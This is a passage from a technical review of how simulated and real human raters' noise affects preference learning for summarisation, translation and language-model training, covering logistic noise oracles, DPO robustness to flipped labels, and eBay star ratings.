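A learner can average out erratic ratings over enough answers, but not rounding or harshness. Harshness doesn't change the order of the translations, so a harsh rater and a generous one would always agree on which of two translations is better if they compared them without noise. This is a practical advantage of asking for preferences when strangers supply the feedback.

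### Fitting the noise to twelve people

The noise levels in *APRIL* were assumptions. A year later, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych replaced them with a measurement based on 120 answers. The twelve people described in the previous section each compared the same ten pairs of summaries, taking 43 seconds per comparison on average.

Their agreement with the hidden score rose with the gap, roughly following a logistic curve. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych therefore estimated m as the value that makes the 120 answers most probable, which was 2.14 on the ten-point scale.

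For one pair of summaries whose scores differ by 1, 7 of the 12 people preferred the higher-scoring summary, and the fitted oracle picks it with probability .618. For another pair, whose scores differ by 5, all 12 people preferred the higher-scoring summary, and the oracle picks it with probability .914.

Dividing the fitted value by 10/3 gives an m of about 0.64 on the 2018 scale, which is between the values of 0.3 and 1 that Gao, Meyer and Gurevych first assumed. With this m, the simulated rater would give the right answer 61% of the time for the summaries with a gap of 0.287.

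Both example pairs were used in the fit, so their agreement with it is not an independent test. Twelve answers are also too few to estimate accuracy on any one pair precisely, since 7 correct out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 28% and 85%. The rise in accuracy with the gap is more convincing, because a rater with a flat 15% error rate would get 7 or fewer right out of 12 only about once in 40 tries.

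However, the study could not detect occasional slips, because only one pair had a gap of 7. If people clicked the wrong button 5% of the time, the expected number of slips on that pair would be 0.6. A later trial with seven other readers tested the fitted oracle again on a smaller scale.

To get 66% agreement, Simpson and colleagues used an m of 1 on a scale that also ran from 0 to 10. But at a gap of 1, their rater is right 73% of the time and the fitted one 61%. The fitted curve also implies about 77% agreement over the ten pairs in the study, where many of the gaps were large. The overall percentage depends heavily on the pairs, so matching it does not reproduce the people's behaviour.

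Each person in the study saw each pair only once. A result of 7 out of 12 could therefore mean that everyone was unsure, or that seven people firmly preferred one summary and five firmly preferred the other. The fitted oracle treats any such split as indecision. That does little harm if a system pools answers from many people. It matters for *APRIL*, which tries to adapt to a single reader, because a reader with firm but unusual tastes would give consistent answers that the system could learn from. The simulated reader instead gives inconsistent answers based on a score that is the same for everyone.

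The simulated rater in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) explicitly represents a pool of people. The randomness in its answers reflects both disagreement between raters and inconsistency within each rater, as if different people had answered the questions in each batch.

### How noise can reveal the hidden score

A logistic rater gives away more than its preferences. Solving the formula for the gap gives

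d = m × ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of picking the better summary. Suppose a learner asks a rater with m = 1 about the same pair again and again, and finds that one summary wins 57.1% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.571/0.429) = 0.286, which is the gap of 0.287 apart from rounding.

A perfect oracle would pick the better summary every time whether the gap in scores was 0.01 or 2, so its answers show only which summary has the higher score. A constant noisy oracle with c = 0.3 would pick the better summary 85% of the time at either gap. The logistic oracle makes more mistakes on this pair than the other two, but only its error rate varies with the gap and so indicates how large the gap is.

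Measuring a single gap this way is slow. After 100 answers about one pair, the standard error of the winning percentage is still about 5 points, which makes the estimated gap uncertain by about 0.2. Learners do better by combining answers about many pairs whose texts share features. They also aren't usually given m, so they can estimate only the ratio d/m, which is enough to tell that one improvement is twice as large as another.

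The sizes of the gaps matter when a system has to make trade-offs. Suppose a change to a summariser makes one summary much better and three others slightly worse. Someone who knew only which version of each summary was better would count three losses against one gain and reject the change, even though the average score might have risen.

When a simulated rater makes no errors, a Bradley–Terry learner may find no best size for its scores. If some set of weights puts every pair in the right order, each doubling of those weights makes every recorded answer more probable. The size of the scores then depends on when training stops or on how strongly the program penalises large weights. If the hidden score is a weighted sum of known features, the learner can still narrow down the relative weights from the order of many summaries.

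Some simulations reveal the difference between two outputs' scores even more directly. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler simulate each preference as a probability. The 0.56 for the two Senate sentences corresponds to log-odds of 0.24, almost exactly the difference in their sentence-BLEU scores, so one such preference contains as much information about the difference as two exact ratings. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* gives the learner only yes-or-no answers drawn from the probabilities. It uses the exact probabilities only to assess the result, where they reduce random variation.

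It is unclear how far real people reveal the strength of their preferences through inconsistency. Someone who slightly prefers one summary may well give the same answer every time. But people differ in how long they take to answer, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* (2024) uses both response times and choices to estimate how strong a preference is. The method relies on a psychological model in which a person gathers evidence until it is strong enough to decide, so a quick answer suggests a clear preference. A simulated rater that returns only a choice cannot be used to test a learner that uses response times.

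### When the learner shares the rater's assumptions

A second advantage of the logistic rule is that the Bradley–Terry learner in *APRIL* starts with the correct model of the rater's mistakes. It treats the rater's choice as a logistic function of the difference in the score it learns. If that score equals U*/m, this is exactly the formula of the logistic noise oracle. Given suitable features and enough answers, the learner will find the scores, which are all it has to find because, unlike with real people, the form of the errors is already known.

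Constant noise shows what can happen when the assumption is wrong. Suppose one summary is far better than another and the learner has already put the gap between their scores at 5. It then predicts a wrong answer less than 1% of the time, so each wrong answer pushes strongly towards a smaller gap, adding about 750 times as much as a right one to the loss that the learner minimises. If the rater errs on 15% of such pairs, the learner will shrink the gap to 1.73, where it predicts 15% errors. The learned scores will then differ only moderately, however large the true gap is.

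A logistic rater almost never makes mistakes on obvious pairs, but a tired person might. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their learners use a Bradley–Terry model of the rater even when the simulated rater follows another rule, and that this may lead to poor inferences. They suggest that a learner might do better if it also estimated the rater's failings. The constant noisy oracles in *APRIL* also test the learner against errors that its model does not account for, which is a good reason to keep them even though the twelve people did not behave that way. Simpson and colleagues use a learner based on Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic rater, but the two curves are so similar that the mismatch is slight.

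The rule also affects which questions are worth asking. Many query methods select pairs whose outcome is hard for the learner to predict. Simpson and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an outcome can be hard to predict. The learner may have too little data on the summaries, which more answers can fix, or the summaries may be almost equally good, in which case the rater's choice will stay close to random. They criticise the Bradley–Terry learner because it cannot separate the two, so it may keep selecting mediocre summaries on which it already has enough data.

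A query method that picks pairs with small quality gaps wastes questions if the rater is logistic, because the answers are almost random. A constant noisy oracle with c = 0.3 would still answer those questions correctly 85% of the time, so the same method would look better. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych switched to dissimilar summaries in 2019 partly because such pairs tend to have larger gaps and people answer them more reliably, an advantage that exists only if errors depend on the gap.

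### Objections to the logistic picture of people

Critics of these models mostly accept that people make more mistakes when the options are close, but doubt that random mistakes around a fixed score adequately describe a person. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object that such models treat people as noisy but unbiased, and argue that a better model has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. "Boltzmann" is the usual name for the logistic rule in reinforcement learning, after a formula in physics.

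They call feedback personal because people differ in character and knowledge. With a suitable interface, a novice who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to judge someone else's attempt. Context also matters. For example, a doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant would. Feedback is also dynamic, since people learn about the system as they use it and their energy and motivation change. The logistic noise oracle, by contrast, uses one hidden score and one m, which stay the same for every question.

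Lindner and El-Assady call *B-Pref* a promising step, but object that its simulated failings are not based on research on cognitive biases or on human data. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych did fit their oracle to data from twelve people, but it represents them all with a single value of m. They estimated that value from ten questions per person, which is too few to show fatigue.

The paper lists eighteen research questions but does not propose a replacement model. It also acknowledges that researchers use simple models because they make learning tractable, and that realistic ones would probably make it harder. Tractability is a fair reason to begin with logistic noise when testing an algorithm, but the number of answers the algorithm needed in simulation may not be enough with people.

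*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated process. Real preferences also depend on fatigue, ambiguity, the instructions, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values. Disagreement about values is the hardest of these to treat as noise, because two people with different values can give opposite answers without either making a mistake.

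Viappiani and Boutilier, who use the logistic rule, raise an even more basic objection. They call a true utility function a methodological convenience, and note research suggesting that people often form their preferences while they are choosing. A reader may not know whether they want names and dates in a summary until they have seen one with too many. Such a reader has no hidden score before the first question, and the order of the questions can influence their answers. Adding more noise to a fixed U* would not reproduce that effect.

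Some later proposals keep the hidden score but model the errors differently. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) presents a model of human behaviour that includes systematic mistakes and adapts to a particular person over a short episode. When a person makes the same mistake every time, this model predicts their behaviour better than one that treats each mistake as independent. The paper also warns that if a model cannot explain what people do when their goal is known, it cannot be used to infer the right goal from their behaviour. However, the experiments were about predicting people and working with them, and the paper leaves learning their goals to future work.

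Other simulated raters use a hidden score learned from human choices. The rater in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the scores of a reward model, which agrees with about 75% of the human preferences in two test sets. The noise level is less arbitrary here than with ROUGE, whose scores are not tied to how often people choose a text. When a reward model learns from people's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, the differences between its scores estimate the log-odds of those choices, so m = 1 is the natural setting.

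A simulated rater can also work without scores. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on about 700,000 preference pairs and used it as the simulated rater. The model reads both answers together and directly estimates which one people would prefer. Such a rater can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as a group of people with different priorities can when they vote. A rater that compares fixed scores cannot have a cycle like this, with or without logistic noise. Without scores, however, the experimenter has no true score for each output and has to judge the trained system by how often it wins against others.

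## How much rater noise can learning tolerate?

In simulations, a learner with many rater answers can still improve when 40% or more of them are wrong, provided the errors are random. A learner with only 10 or 100 answers tolerates much less noise. Extra answers don't average out errors that consistently favour one kind of text.

### Why noise gets worse towards 50%

If a rater answers wrongly with the same probability ε on every pair, then over many answers about similar pairs, right answers outnumber wrong ones by a fraction 1 − 2ε of the total. The learner can learn only from this surplus. As ε rises, the surplus shrinks, but the random variation around it stays about the same size. The number of answers needed to detect the surplus is inversely proportional to its square, so as a rule of thumb a noisy rater has to give about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many answers as a perfect one.

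| Wrong answers | Surplus of right answers | Answers needed, relative to a perfect rater |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

Raising the raters' error rate from zero to 20% roughly triples the number of answers needed for learning, and raising it from 40% to 45% quadruples it. At 50% the answers contain no information, so no number of them is enough.

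Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved a more exact version for language models. In their set-up, a model learns which of two one-word replies suits a statement, and its internal representations of the two kinds of statement cluster around two directions. They show that the error on new statements stays close to zero as long as

ε ≤ 1/2 − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

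where N is the number of preferences, γ measures how tightly the clusters are packed, and C is a constant. The last factor falls from 0.083 at 1,000 preferences to 0.011 at 100,000, so the tolerable noise rate approaches 50% as the data grow, and gets there sooner when the two kinds of statement are easy to tell apart. Apart from the logarithm, this is the same inverse-square relationship as in the table. The proof covers the early steps of training and a very simple task, so it supports the shape of the curve better than any particular number on it.

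### Summaries learned from 10 or 100 answers

*APRIL* has the smallest budgets. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych tested five simulated raters on the 50 topics of DUC'04. They first used Kendall's τ to measure how well the learned ranking of the candidate summaries matched the ranking by the hidden ROUGE-based score. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They then graded the final summaries with ROUGE. The table shows the results after 100 answers for three ways of choosing which pairs the rater compares. The final summaries come from the uncertainty rule.

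| Simulated rater | τ, random pairs | τ, SPPI's pairs | τ, uncertainty rule | ROUGE-1 of final summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (heuristic only) | .206 | .206 | .206 | .372 |
| perfect | .258 | .340 | .418 | .415 |
| constant noise, c = 0.1 | .248 | .317 | .386 | .411 |
| constant noise, c = 0.3 | .212 | .271 | .330 | .404 |
| logistic noise, m = 0.3 | .231 | .277 | .324 | .407 |
| logistic noise, m = 1 | .210 | .225 | .225 | .391 |

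A τ of .206 means that the heuristic alone orders about 60% of pairs correctly. A hundred perfect answers raise this to 71%, but a hundred answers from the noisiest rater (logistic noise with m = 1) raise it only to 61%. By this measure, the noise removes over 90% of the gain from perfect answers.

With the noisiest rater, the final summaries still gain .019 in ROUGE-1 over the heuristic, which is 44% of the .043 gained with a perfect rater. On the two older datasets, the share is 59% for DUC'01 and 44% for DUC'02.

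An experiment by Simpson and colleagues suggests why a poor ranking can still produce a decent summary. They trained a summariser directly on the hidden score, but gave the same low reward to all candidates below a cut-off. The summaries improved as the cut-off rose, until about 90% of the candidates shared the same reward. The learner therefore hardly needs to rank the bad summaries correctly, but τ counts pairs of bad summaries as heavily as any other pairs.

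Ten answers from the perfect rater gave a higher ROUGE-1 (.410) than a hundred answers with 15% errors (.404), although by the rule of thumb above those hundred answers should be worth about 49 perfect ones. One possible reason is that Gao, Meyer and Gurevych gave the learned score more weight when they had 100 answers, however noisy the rater was, so a noisy rater's mistakes had more influence on the result. The researchers leave a more systematic choice of this weight to later work.

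The older method, SPPI, has no heuristic to fall back on. After ten answers with a 15% error rate, its summaries had a ROUGE-1 of .370, slightly below the .372 it reached with no answers. The seven people who later compared the two methods read only summaries learned from the perfect oracle, so their judgments don't measure the effect of noise.

In the journal version, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych replaced the assumed noise with the logistic noise they had fitted to twelve people, and replaced the summariser's linear model with a small neural network. On DUC'04, the new method's ROUGE-1 rose from .373 with no answers to .388 after 10, .396 after 50 and .407 after 100, while SPPI reached .381 after 100. On DUC'01, the new method rose from .325 to .357, and SPPI from .323 to .325.

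These gains are real but modest. A summariser rewarded with the hidden score itself reached .492 on DUC'04. A hundred answers with realistic noise closed 29% of the gap between the heuristic and that upper limit, and 25% and 18% of the gap on the other two datasets. The simulations with the fitted noise did not include a perfect rater, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap is due to noise.

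Some studies that simulate a rater test only one noise level. *Make The Most of Prior Data* (Nguyen, Nghiem and colleagues, 2022) reuses the constant noisy oracle for a summariser that learns from up to 320 documents. The oracle answers at random 10% of the time, which gives 5% errors, whereas the twelve people disagreed with the ROUGE-based score about a third of the time. Adding a single mild noise setting makes a simulation look more realistic but doesn't show much about how the method copes with noise.

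### Which questions to ask a noisy rater

The table above also shows that the best way to choose pairs depends on the kind of noise. With a perfect rater, the uncertainty rule beats SPPI's rule by .078 in τ. The lead is .059 under constant noise with c = 0.3 and .047 under logistic noise with m = 0.3, and it disappears under logistic noise with m = 1.

SPPI's rule tends to select very unequal pairs, which helps only if the rater makes fewer errors on them, as a logistic rater does. The uncertainty rule selects more useful summaries to ask the rater about, but with m = 1 the harm from wrong answers cancels out this benefit.

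An experimenter who simulated only constant noise would have recommended the uncertainty rule without reservation. With the fitted noise, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych found that asking about pairs of summaries that differ as much as possible worked better. After 100 answers on DUC'01, Spearman's rank correlation between the learned scores and the hidden ones was .319 with dissimilar pairs and .289 with SPPI's rule, up from .194 with no answers.

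Simpson and colleagues found an even better approach. Their rule always includes the summary that currently looks best and pairs it with the one most likely to beat it by a worthwhile amount. This can seem counterproductive, because such pairs can be close, and a logistic rater errs most on close pairs.

The rule relies on a learner that keeps both an estimate of each summary's quality and a measure of how unsure that estimate is. Let D be the estimated quality of a candidate minus that of the current best, and let s be the standard deviation of that difference. The expected improvement is

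s × (z × Φ(z) + φ(z)), with z = D/s

where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability, as in the previous section, and φ is its height. Take two candidates that both seem to be 1 point worse than the current best. If s is 0.5 for the first, its expected improvement is 0.004. If s is 2 for the second, because the learner knows little about it, the expected improvement is 0.40. The rule asks about the second and leaves the first alone.

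Simpson and colleagues tested learning from noisy answers with their logistic rater, which agrees with the hidden score in only 66% of comparisons. On DUC'04, the final summaries had a ROUGE-1 of .375 with no answers. Twenty answers raised it to .390 with the older learner and uncertainty rule, and to .419 with the new learner and expected improvement. Most of the difference comes from the choice of questions, since the new learner reached only .383 with random pairs. With 100 answers and richer text features, the older method scored .377 and the new one .422.

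So 20 well-chosen answers did more than 100 badly chosen ones, even though a third of the answers were wrong in both cases. The features also differed, however, and the richer ones need more data. On DUC'01, expected improvement produced better top summaries than the older method after 20 answers, but it ranked the candidates less well overall. Its scores for all the candidates had a correlation of .303 with the hidden score, compared with .340 for the older method.

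The question-answering experiments used ten answers per question and a more reliable rater, which was right 83% of the time. On questions about Apple products, the existing system put the accepted answer first 32% of the time. Expected improvement raised this to 62%, but a rule that picked the pair with the least predictable outcome lowered it to 29%. Simpson and colleagues attribute the drop to the way this rule chooses pairs, not to the rater's errors. The rule first compares poor candidates about which little is known, and the winner of each comparison gets a higher score, sometimes enough to overtake better answers that the rater hasn't compared yet.

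### Noisy ratings in translation

Nguyen and colleagues used far more feedback. They trained translation systems on transcripts of TED talks, then had them translate about 167,000 German and 165,000 Chinese sentences into English and gave each translation one simulated rating. With exact ratings, the average sentence-BLEU of the rated translations rose by 2.82 points from 38.26 for German and by 1.08 points from 32.79 for Chinese.

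They then applied the three kinds of imperfection described in the previous section.

- **Coarse ratings** did no harm with six or more levels. With only a thumbs up or a thumbs down, the systems gained less, but still at least a point.
- **Erratic ratings** did the most harm. The systems coped with about 20% of the variance found among human raters without losing anything. At the full human level they lost about 30% of the gain, which leaves roughly 2.0 points for German and 0.8 for Chinese. Even at five times the human variance, they ended up better than they began.
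- **Harsh or generous ratings** cost less than 10% of the gain in most settings. The exception was the harshest rater (ρ = 4), which cost the Chinese system 35%.

The loss is only 30%, despite the erratic ratings, because the errors average to zero. At the German system's average score of 38, the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of about 24 points, more than eight times the whole improvement. But the system updates its parameters after every 64 sentences, and the average error over 64 ratings is about 3 points. Over the full set, it is about 0.06 points.

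The harsh rater impairs learning by shrinking the differences between scores. With ρ = 4, scores of 0.3 and 0.4 end up less than 0.02 apart, so the system has very little to learn from.

According to a footnote, the systems had already seen over 95% of the feedback sentences, with reference translations, in earlier training. The headline gains of 2.82 and 1.08 therefore mostly show how well ratings can improve translations of familiar sentences. Nguyen and colleagues measured performance on new sentences separately, using ordinary BLEU over the whole test set, and found gains of 1.82 and 0.86. They report that noise affected these gains similarly.

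The gap between gains on familiar and new sentences was larger for systems with little earlier training. Ratings raised the weaker German system's sentence-BLEU by 7.07 points on the feedback sentences, but its test-set BLEU by only 1.61. Reference translations for the same sentences raised test-set BLEU by 3.94. Sentence-BLEU and test-set BLEU aren't directly comparable, but someone who saw only the sentence-BLEU gain would badly overestimate what the ratings had achieved.

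### Noisy preferences for language models

By 2024, researchers were mostly using preferences to train general language models, and they had far more preference data than *APRIL* did. Later work on preference noise often cites an experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler. Its models are small and old by current standards, but its design is unusually clean.

They started with T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, and trained it on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversation. For each prompt the model wrote eight outputs, which they grouped into four pairs. A gold reward model with 11 billion parameters scored the outputs, and one of three noisy oracles turned the scores into preferences. The three oracles used random flips, logistic noise and Gaussian noise respectively, each at rates from 5% to 50%.

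The model then learned from the preferences by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model. If π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, y₁ is the preferred output and y₂ the rejected one, DPO minimises the average of

−log σ(β × [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and β is a constant. The quantity in square brackets grows when the model makes the preferred output more likely, relative to where it began, and the rejected one less likely. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the change in log-probability as the score. Plain DPO takes every preference at face value.

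In the final evaluation, the gold model compared the trained model's outputs with those of the original. When fewer than 30% of the preferences were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons at 45% noise but fewer than half at 50%, so training on pure noise made it worse. The rule of thumb predicts this pattern, because a large dataset can supply six times as many answers as learning would need without noise, but not a hundred times as many.

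Later studies also found that random errors in up to 30% or 40% of labels do limited damage, though the size of the loss varies. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% on Anthropic HH, a public collection of human preferences between assistant replies. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), flipping 20% lowered DPO's performance by 8.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model picks the better of two answers. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the scaling trend held when logistic noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, although the accompanying theory requires more comparisons.

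### Filtering out doubtful pairs

Gao, Alon and Metzler also tested ways to limit the damage. Keeping the DPO-trained model closer to the original did not help. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made it worse. Discarding data worked better, but only for two of the three kinds of noise.

Their filter computes the gold model's confidence that one output is better than the other, as 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gap between their scores, and drops every pair below a threshold. It uses only the size of the gap, not the recorded preference. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of 1.39 and removed more than half of the pairs, but models trained on the remaining pairs still did consistently better under logistic and Gaussian noise. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data, and performance fell.

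The filter works because these two kinds of noise concentrate errors in close pairs. In the logistic setting that gives 20% errors on Reddit summaries, the rater is wrong half the time on a tie, 18% of the time at a gap of 1.39 and 3% of the time at a gap of 3. Dropping the close pairs leaves a set with a lower error rate than the original. Random flips affect all pairs equally, so filtering leaves the error rate unchanged and only reduces the number of pairs.

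Real projects don't have the gold model. If they did, they could use it to correct every wrong label. They usually substitute a reward model trained on the same noisy preferences. Its score gaps are less accurate, and for some kinds of text it may score the worse output much higher.

The gold model is also the final judge, so the filter selects the pairs whose members receive very different scores from the judge. This selection could explain the benefit without any reduction in noise. However, the same filter and judge produced no improvement with random flips, which is evidence against this explanation. The size of the benefit with an imperfect filter and human judges is still unknown.

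### Does the rate matter more than the type?

Gao, Alon and Metzler found no significant difference between their three kinds of noise at equal rates, and concluded that the model's performance depends on the rate of noise, not the type. Im and Li give some theoretical support for this. They convert logistic noise into an equivalent rate of random flips and prove that the same guarantee then holds, apart from corrections that are negligible for models of normal size.

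In both results, every kind of noise produces errors that are independent from pair to pair, and the right answer remains the more likely one for any given pair. With enough data, a learner that follows the majority will therefore reach the right order. None of the noise consistently biases ratings towards shorter texts, politer texts or any other feature.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic HH, flipping labels either at random or according to length, to make shorter replies seem better. They then measured how often the model ordered the preferences in a test set correctly. One method they compared, Dr.DPO, is a variant of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels, but it did worse than plain DPO once the length-dependent flips reached 20% of the data.

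A moderate overall noise rate can hide a much higher rate among certain pairs. Suppose the longer reply is better in half of all pairs, and flips affect only those pairs. If the overall noise rate is 20%, 40% of the labels in that half are wrong. At 30% overall, 60% are wrong, and more data will only reinforce the learned preference for short replies. Methods like Dr.DPO, which reduce the influence of pairs that don't fit, may speed this up, because the correct labels now look like the exceptions.

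The newer evidence confirms the 2024 finding only for errors that don't depend on the texts being rated. Even for those errors, how to handle the noise depends on its type, as the filtering results and *APRIL*'s choice of questions both show. Real raters probably make both text-dependent and text-independent errors. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that real users may err systematically, and Gao, Alon and Metzler left mixtures of noise for later work.

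The usual mathematical description of noise makes systematic errors easy to overlook. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) attributes wrong labels to cognitive errors and social biases, then represents both by a noise rate below one half. That is reasonable for slips of attention, but a social bias would affect some comparisons far more than others, and could make most answers wrong on the comparisons where it matters most.

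### Training methods that allow for noise

Many researchers have modified DPO to make it more robust to wrong labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists six such methods. The simplest, cDPO, replaces each definite preference with a probability, so that a label counts as, say, 80% certain.

Another, rDPO, tries to cancel the noise exactly. Let A be the DPO loss for the correct preference and B the loss for the reverse. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, rDPO replaces the loss for each recorded preference with

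((1 − ε) × loss as recorded − ε × loss if reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

A correct label, which has probability 1 − ε, contributes ((1 − ε)A − εB)/(1 − 2ε). A flipped label, which has probability ε, contributes ((1 − ε)B − εA)/(1 − 2ε). In the average, the B terms cancel and the A terms add up to A, which is the loss with clean labels. But dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies random variation, by a factor of 10 at 45% noise, and the formula is undefined at 50% because the divisor is zero.

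The correction is exact, but it may not help much. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* includes a direct comparison on Anthropic HH, averaged over ten runs. "Sigmoid" is one of the paper's two proposed loss functions, and ROPO filters out suspicious examples during training.

| Flipped labels | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
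| 20% | 81.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 84.4 |
| 30% | 81.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 83.9 |
| 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 82.1 |

Neither cDPO nor rDPO beats plain DPO by more than 0.1 points at any noise rate. Random flips below 50% weaken the apparent strength of every preference but don't change its direction, so these corrections may have little to fix. ROPO beats DPO throughout, by 1.8 points with clean labels and 1.6 points at 40% noise, so it seems to be a better method generally but no more resistant to noise. There is stronger evidence that the sigmoid loss resists noise, since its lead over DPO grows from 1.3 to 2.5 points.

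Cho, Kim and Kim's own method, GAPO, shifts the model's parameters slightly in an unfavourable direction and gives less weight to the preferences whose fit worsens most. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 20% of its labels flipped and compared GAPO with SimPO, a relative of DPO that makes no allowance for noise. GAPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.8%, compared with 25.1% for SimPO. With clean labels, the figures were 35.7% and 32.1%. Both methods therefore lost about 22% of their win rate, so GAPO performed better on this test but was no more robust to noise. Its results with length-dependent flips are stronger evidence of robustness, because GAPO declined gradually while Dr.DPO collapsed.

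Other recent methods try to work out which labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) learns a separate weight for each comparison, because a correction based on one overall noise rate treats them all alike. *PORT* (2026) weights individual words or word fragments, because a pair may be only partly misleading. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance that a label is flipped depend on the pair, and proves that training on the flipped data then leads to the same solution as training on clean data, provided the model of the flips is correct. The proof that the method learns this model quickly assumes an accurate reward model or policy at the start, and a project that already had one would have less need of the method.

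Protecting against noise can also hurt performance when there is little of it. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) used a reward model as the truth and trained a small language model at two noise levels. The paper's robust variants tended to do slightly worse than the ordinary methods at the lower noise level and better at the higher one. Choosing between them therefore requires a rough estimate of the noise rate, which is easy to get in a simulation but hard to get from people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, while *PORT* cites studies that put it between 20% and 40%.

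## Do findings from simulated raters hold with real people?

Few studies in translation and summarisation have tested the same learning methods with both simulated and human raters. In those that did, the method that performed best in simulation usually performed best with people too, but the size of the gain in simulation predicted the gain with people much less reliably. In the largest study, human ratings produced no gain because they were almost unrelated to translation quality.

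### Star ratings on eBay

eBay's Spanish site shows machine translations of English product titles. A shopper who moved the mouse over a title saw the original, along with five stars and an invitation to rate the translation. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles.

A shop can't try out odd translations on its customers, so the system had to learn from stored translations and their ratings. The researchers compared two ways of doing this. Deterministic Propensity Matching (DPM) maximises the average of

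Δ(y) × p̄(y|x)

where Δ(y) is the rating of the stored translation y minus the running average of ratings, and p̄(y|x) is the translation's probability as a share of the total for the current batch. Translations with above-average ratings become more probable and the others less so. The Doubly Controlled method (DC) also trains a reward estimator on the stored ratings and adds the term

Σ Δ̂(y′) × p(y′|x)

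where Δ̂(y′) is the estimated rating, again relative to its average, and the sum covers five translations sampled from the system. DC can therefore learn about translations that nobody has rated.

Kreutzer and colleagues ran both methods on the shoppers' star ratings. They also ran them on 62,162 titles with hidden references, using sentence-BLEU as the rating. The table shows BLEU scores on 1,000 new titles.

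| Training | Simulated ratings | Shoppers' stars |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28.38 | 28.38 |
| DPM | 30.19 | 28.19 |
| DPM, ratings shuffled | 28.20 | 28.19 |
| DC | 31.11 | 28.41 |

Shuffling the simulated ratings among the translations eliminated DPM's gain, which confirms that the ratings had caused it. With the shoppers' star ratings, however, DPM did no better than when those ratings were shuffled at random.

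The two columns differ in more than the rater. The stored translations came from the untrained system in the simulation and from eBay's production system in the real data. For DC, the researchers also used a learning rate a thousand times smaller with the real star ratings. The learning rate for DPM was the same in both, so DPM gives the cleaner comparison.

The new system improved when it imitated all of the production system's translations and ignored the stars, so the translations themselves were not the problem. Its BLEU rose to 31.98 this way, and to 34.47 with an extra reward for sampled translations that resembled the stored ones. Using only five-star translations gave 34.35, which was not significantly better than the 34.16 from a random selection of the same size.

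### What was wrong with the stars

Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. The correlation between their average ratings and the shoppers' was −0.05. The experts also hardly agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.12. Their ratings are therefore a weak standard for comparison, although this version of kappa probably understates their agreement because it treats a four and a five as no closer than a one and a five.

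Another three experts judged whether 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings were reasonable. By majority vote, they accepted 42.3%. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. For example, they rejected the one-star rating that shoppers gave the title of a packet of bean seeds. The experts' average rating for that title was 4.66.

Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have been rating the picture, the product or their experience with the seller. Nobody had told them what the stars meant. Also, many product titles are strings of keywords, so it is hard to say what a good translation would look like.

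Star ratings were much harder to learn than sentence-BLEU scores. The researchers trained one reward estimator on about 60,000 sentence-BLEU scores and another on about 62,000 star ratings, then tested each on ratings not used in its training. The correlation between estimated and actual ratings was 0.88 for sentence-BLEU and 0.12 for stars. Over half of the titles had five stars, so an estimator could keep its average error fairly low by always predicting a value near the mean. The star estimator also greatly overrated translations with serious faults. DC raised the estimated star rating of the system's translations by 1.49 points on a scale of 100 without improving their BLEU.

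In the simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, systems could still learn from erratic or generous ratings. Every simulated rating was a distorted version of a hidden score, so a system could recover the score from enough ratings. The eBay star ratings were also erratic and generous, but they had a further flaw that the simulations left out. If a shopper gives one star because the parcel came late, the rating doesn't reflect the quality of the translation, and collecting more ratings like it doesn't help.

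### Learning from searches

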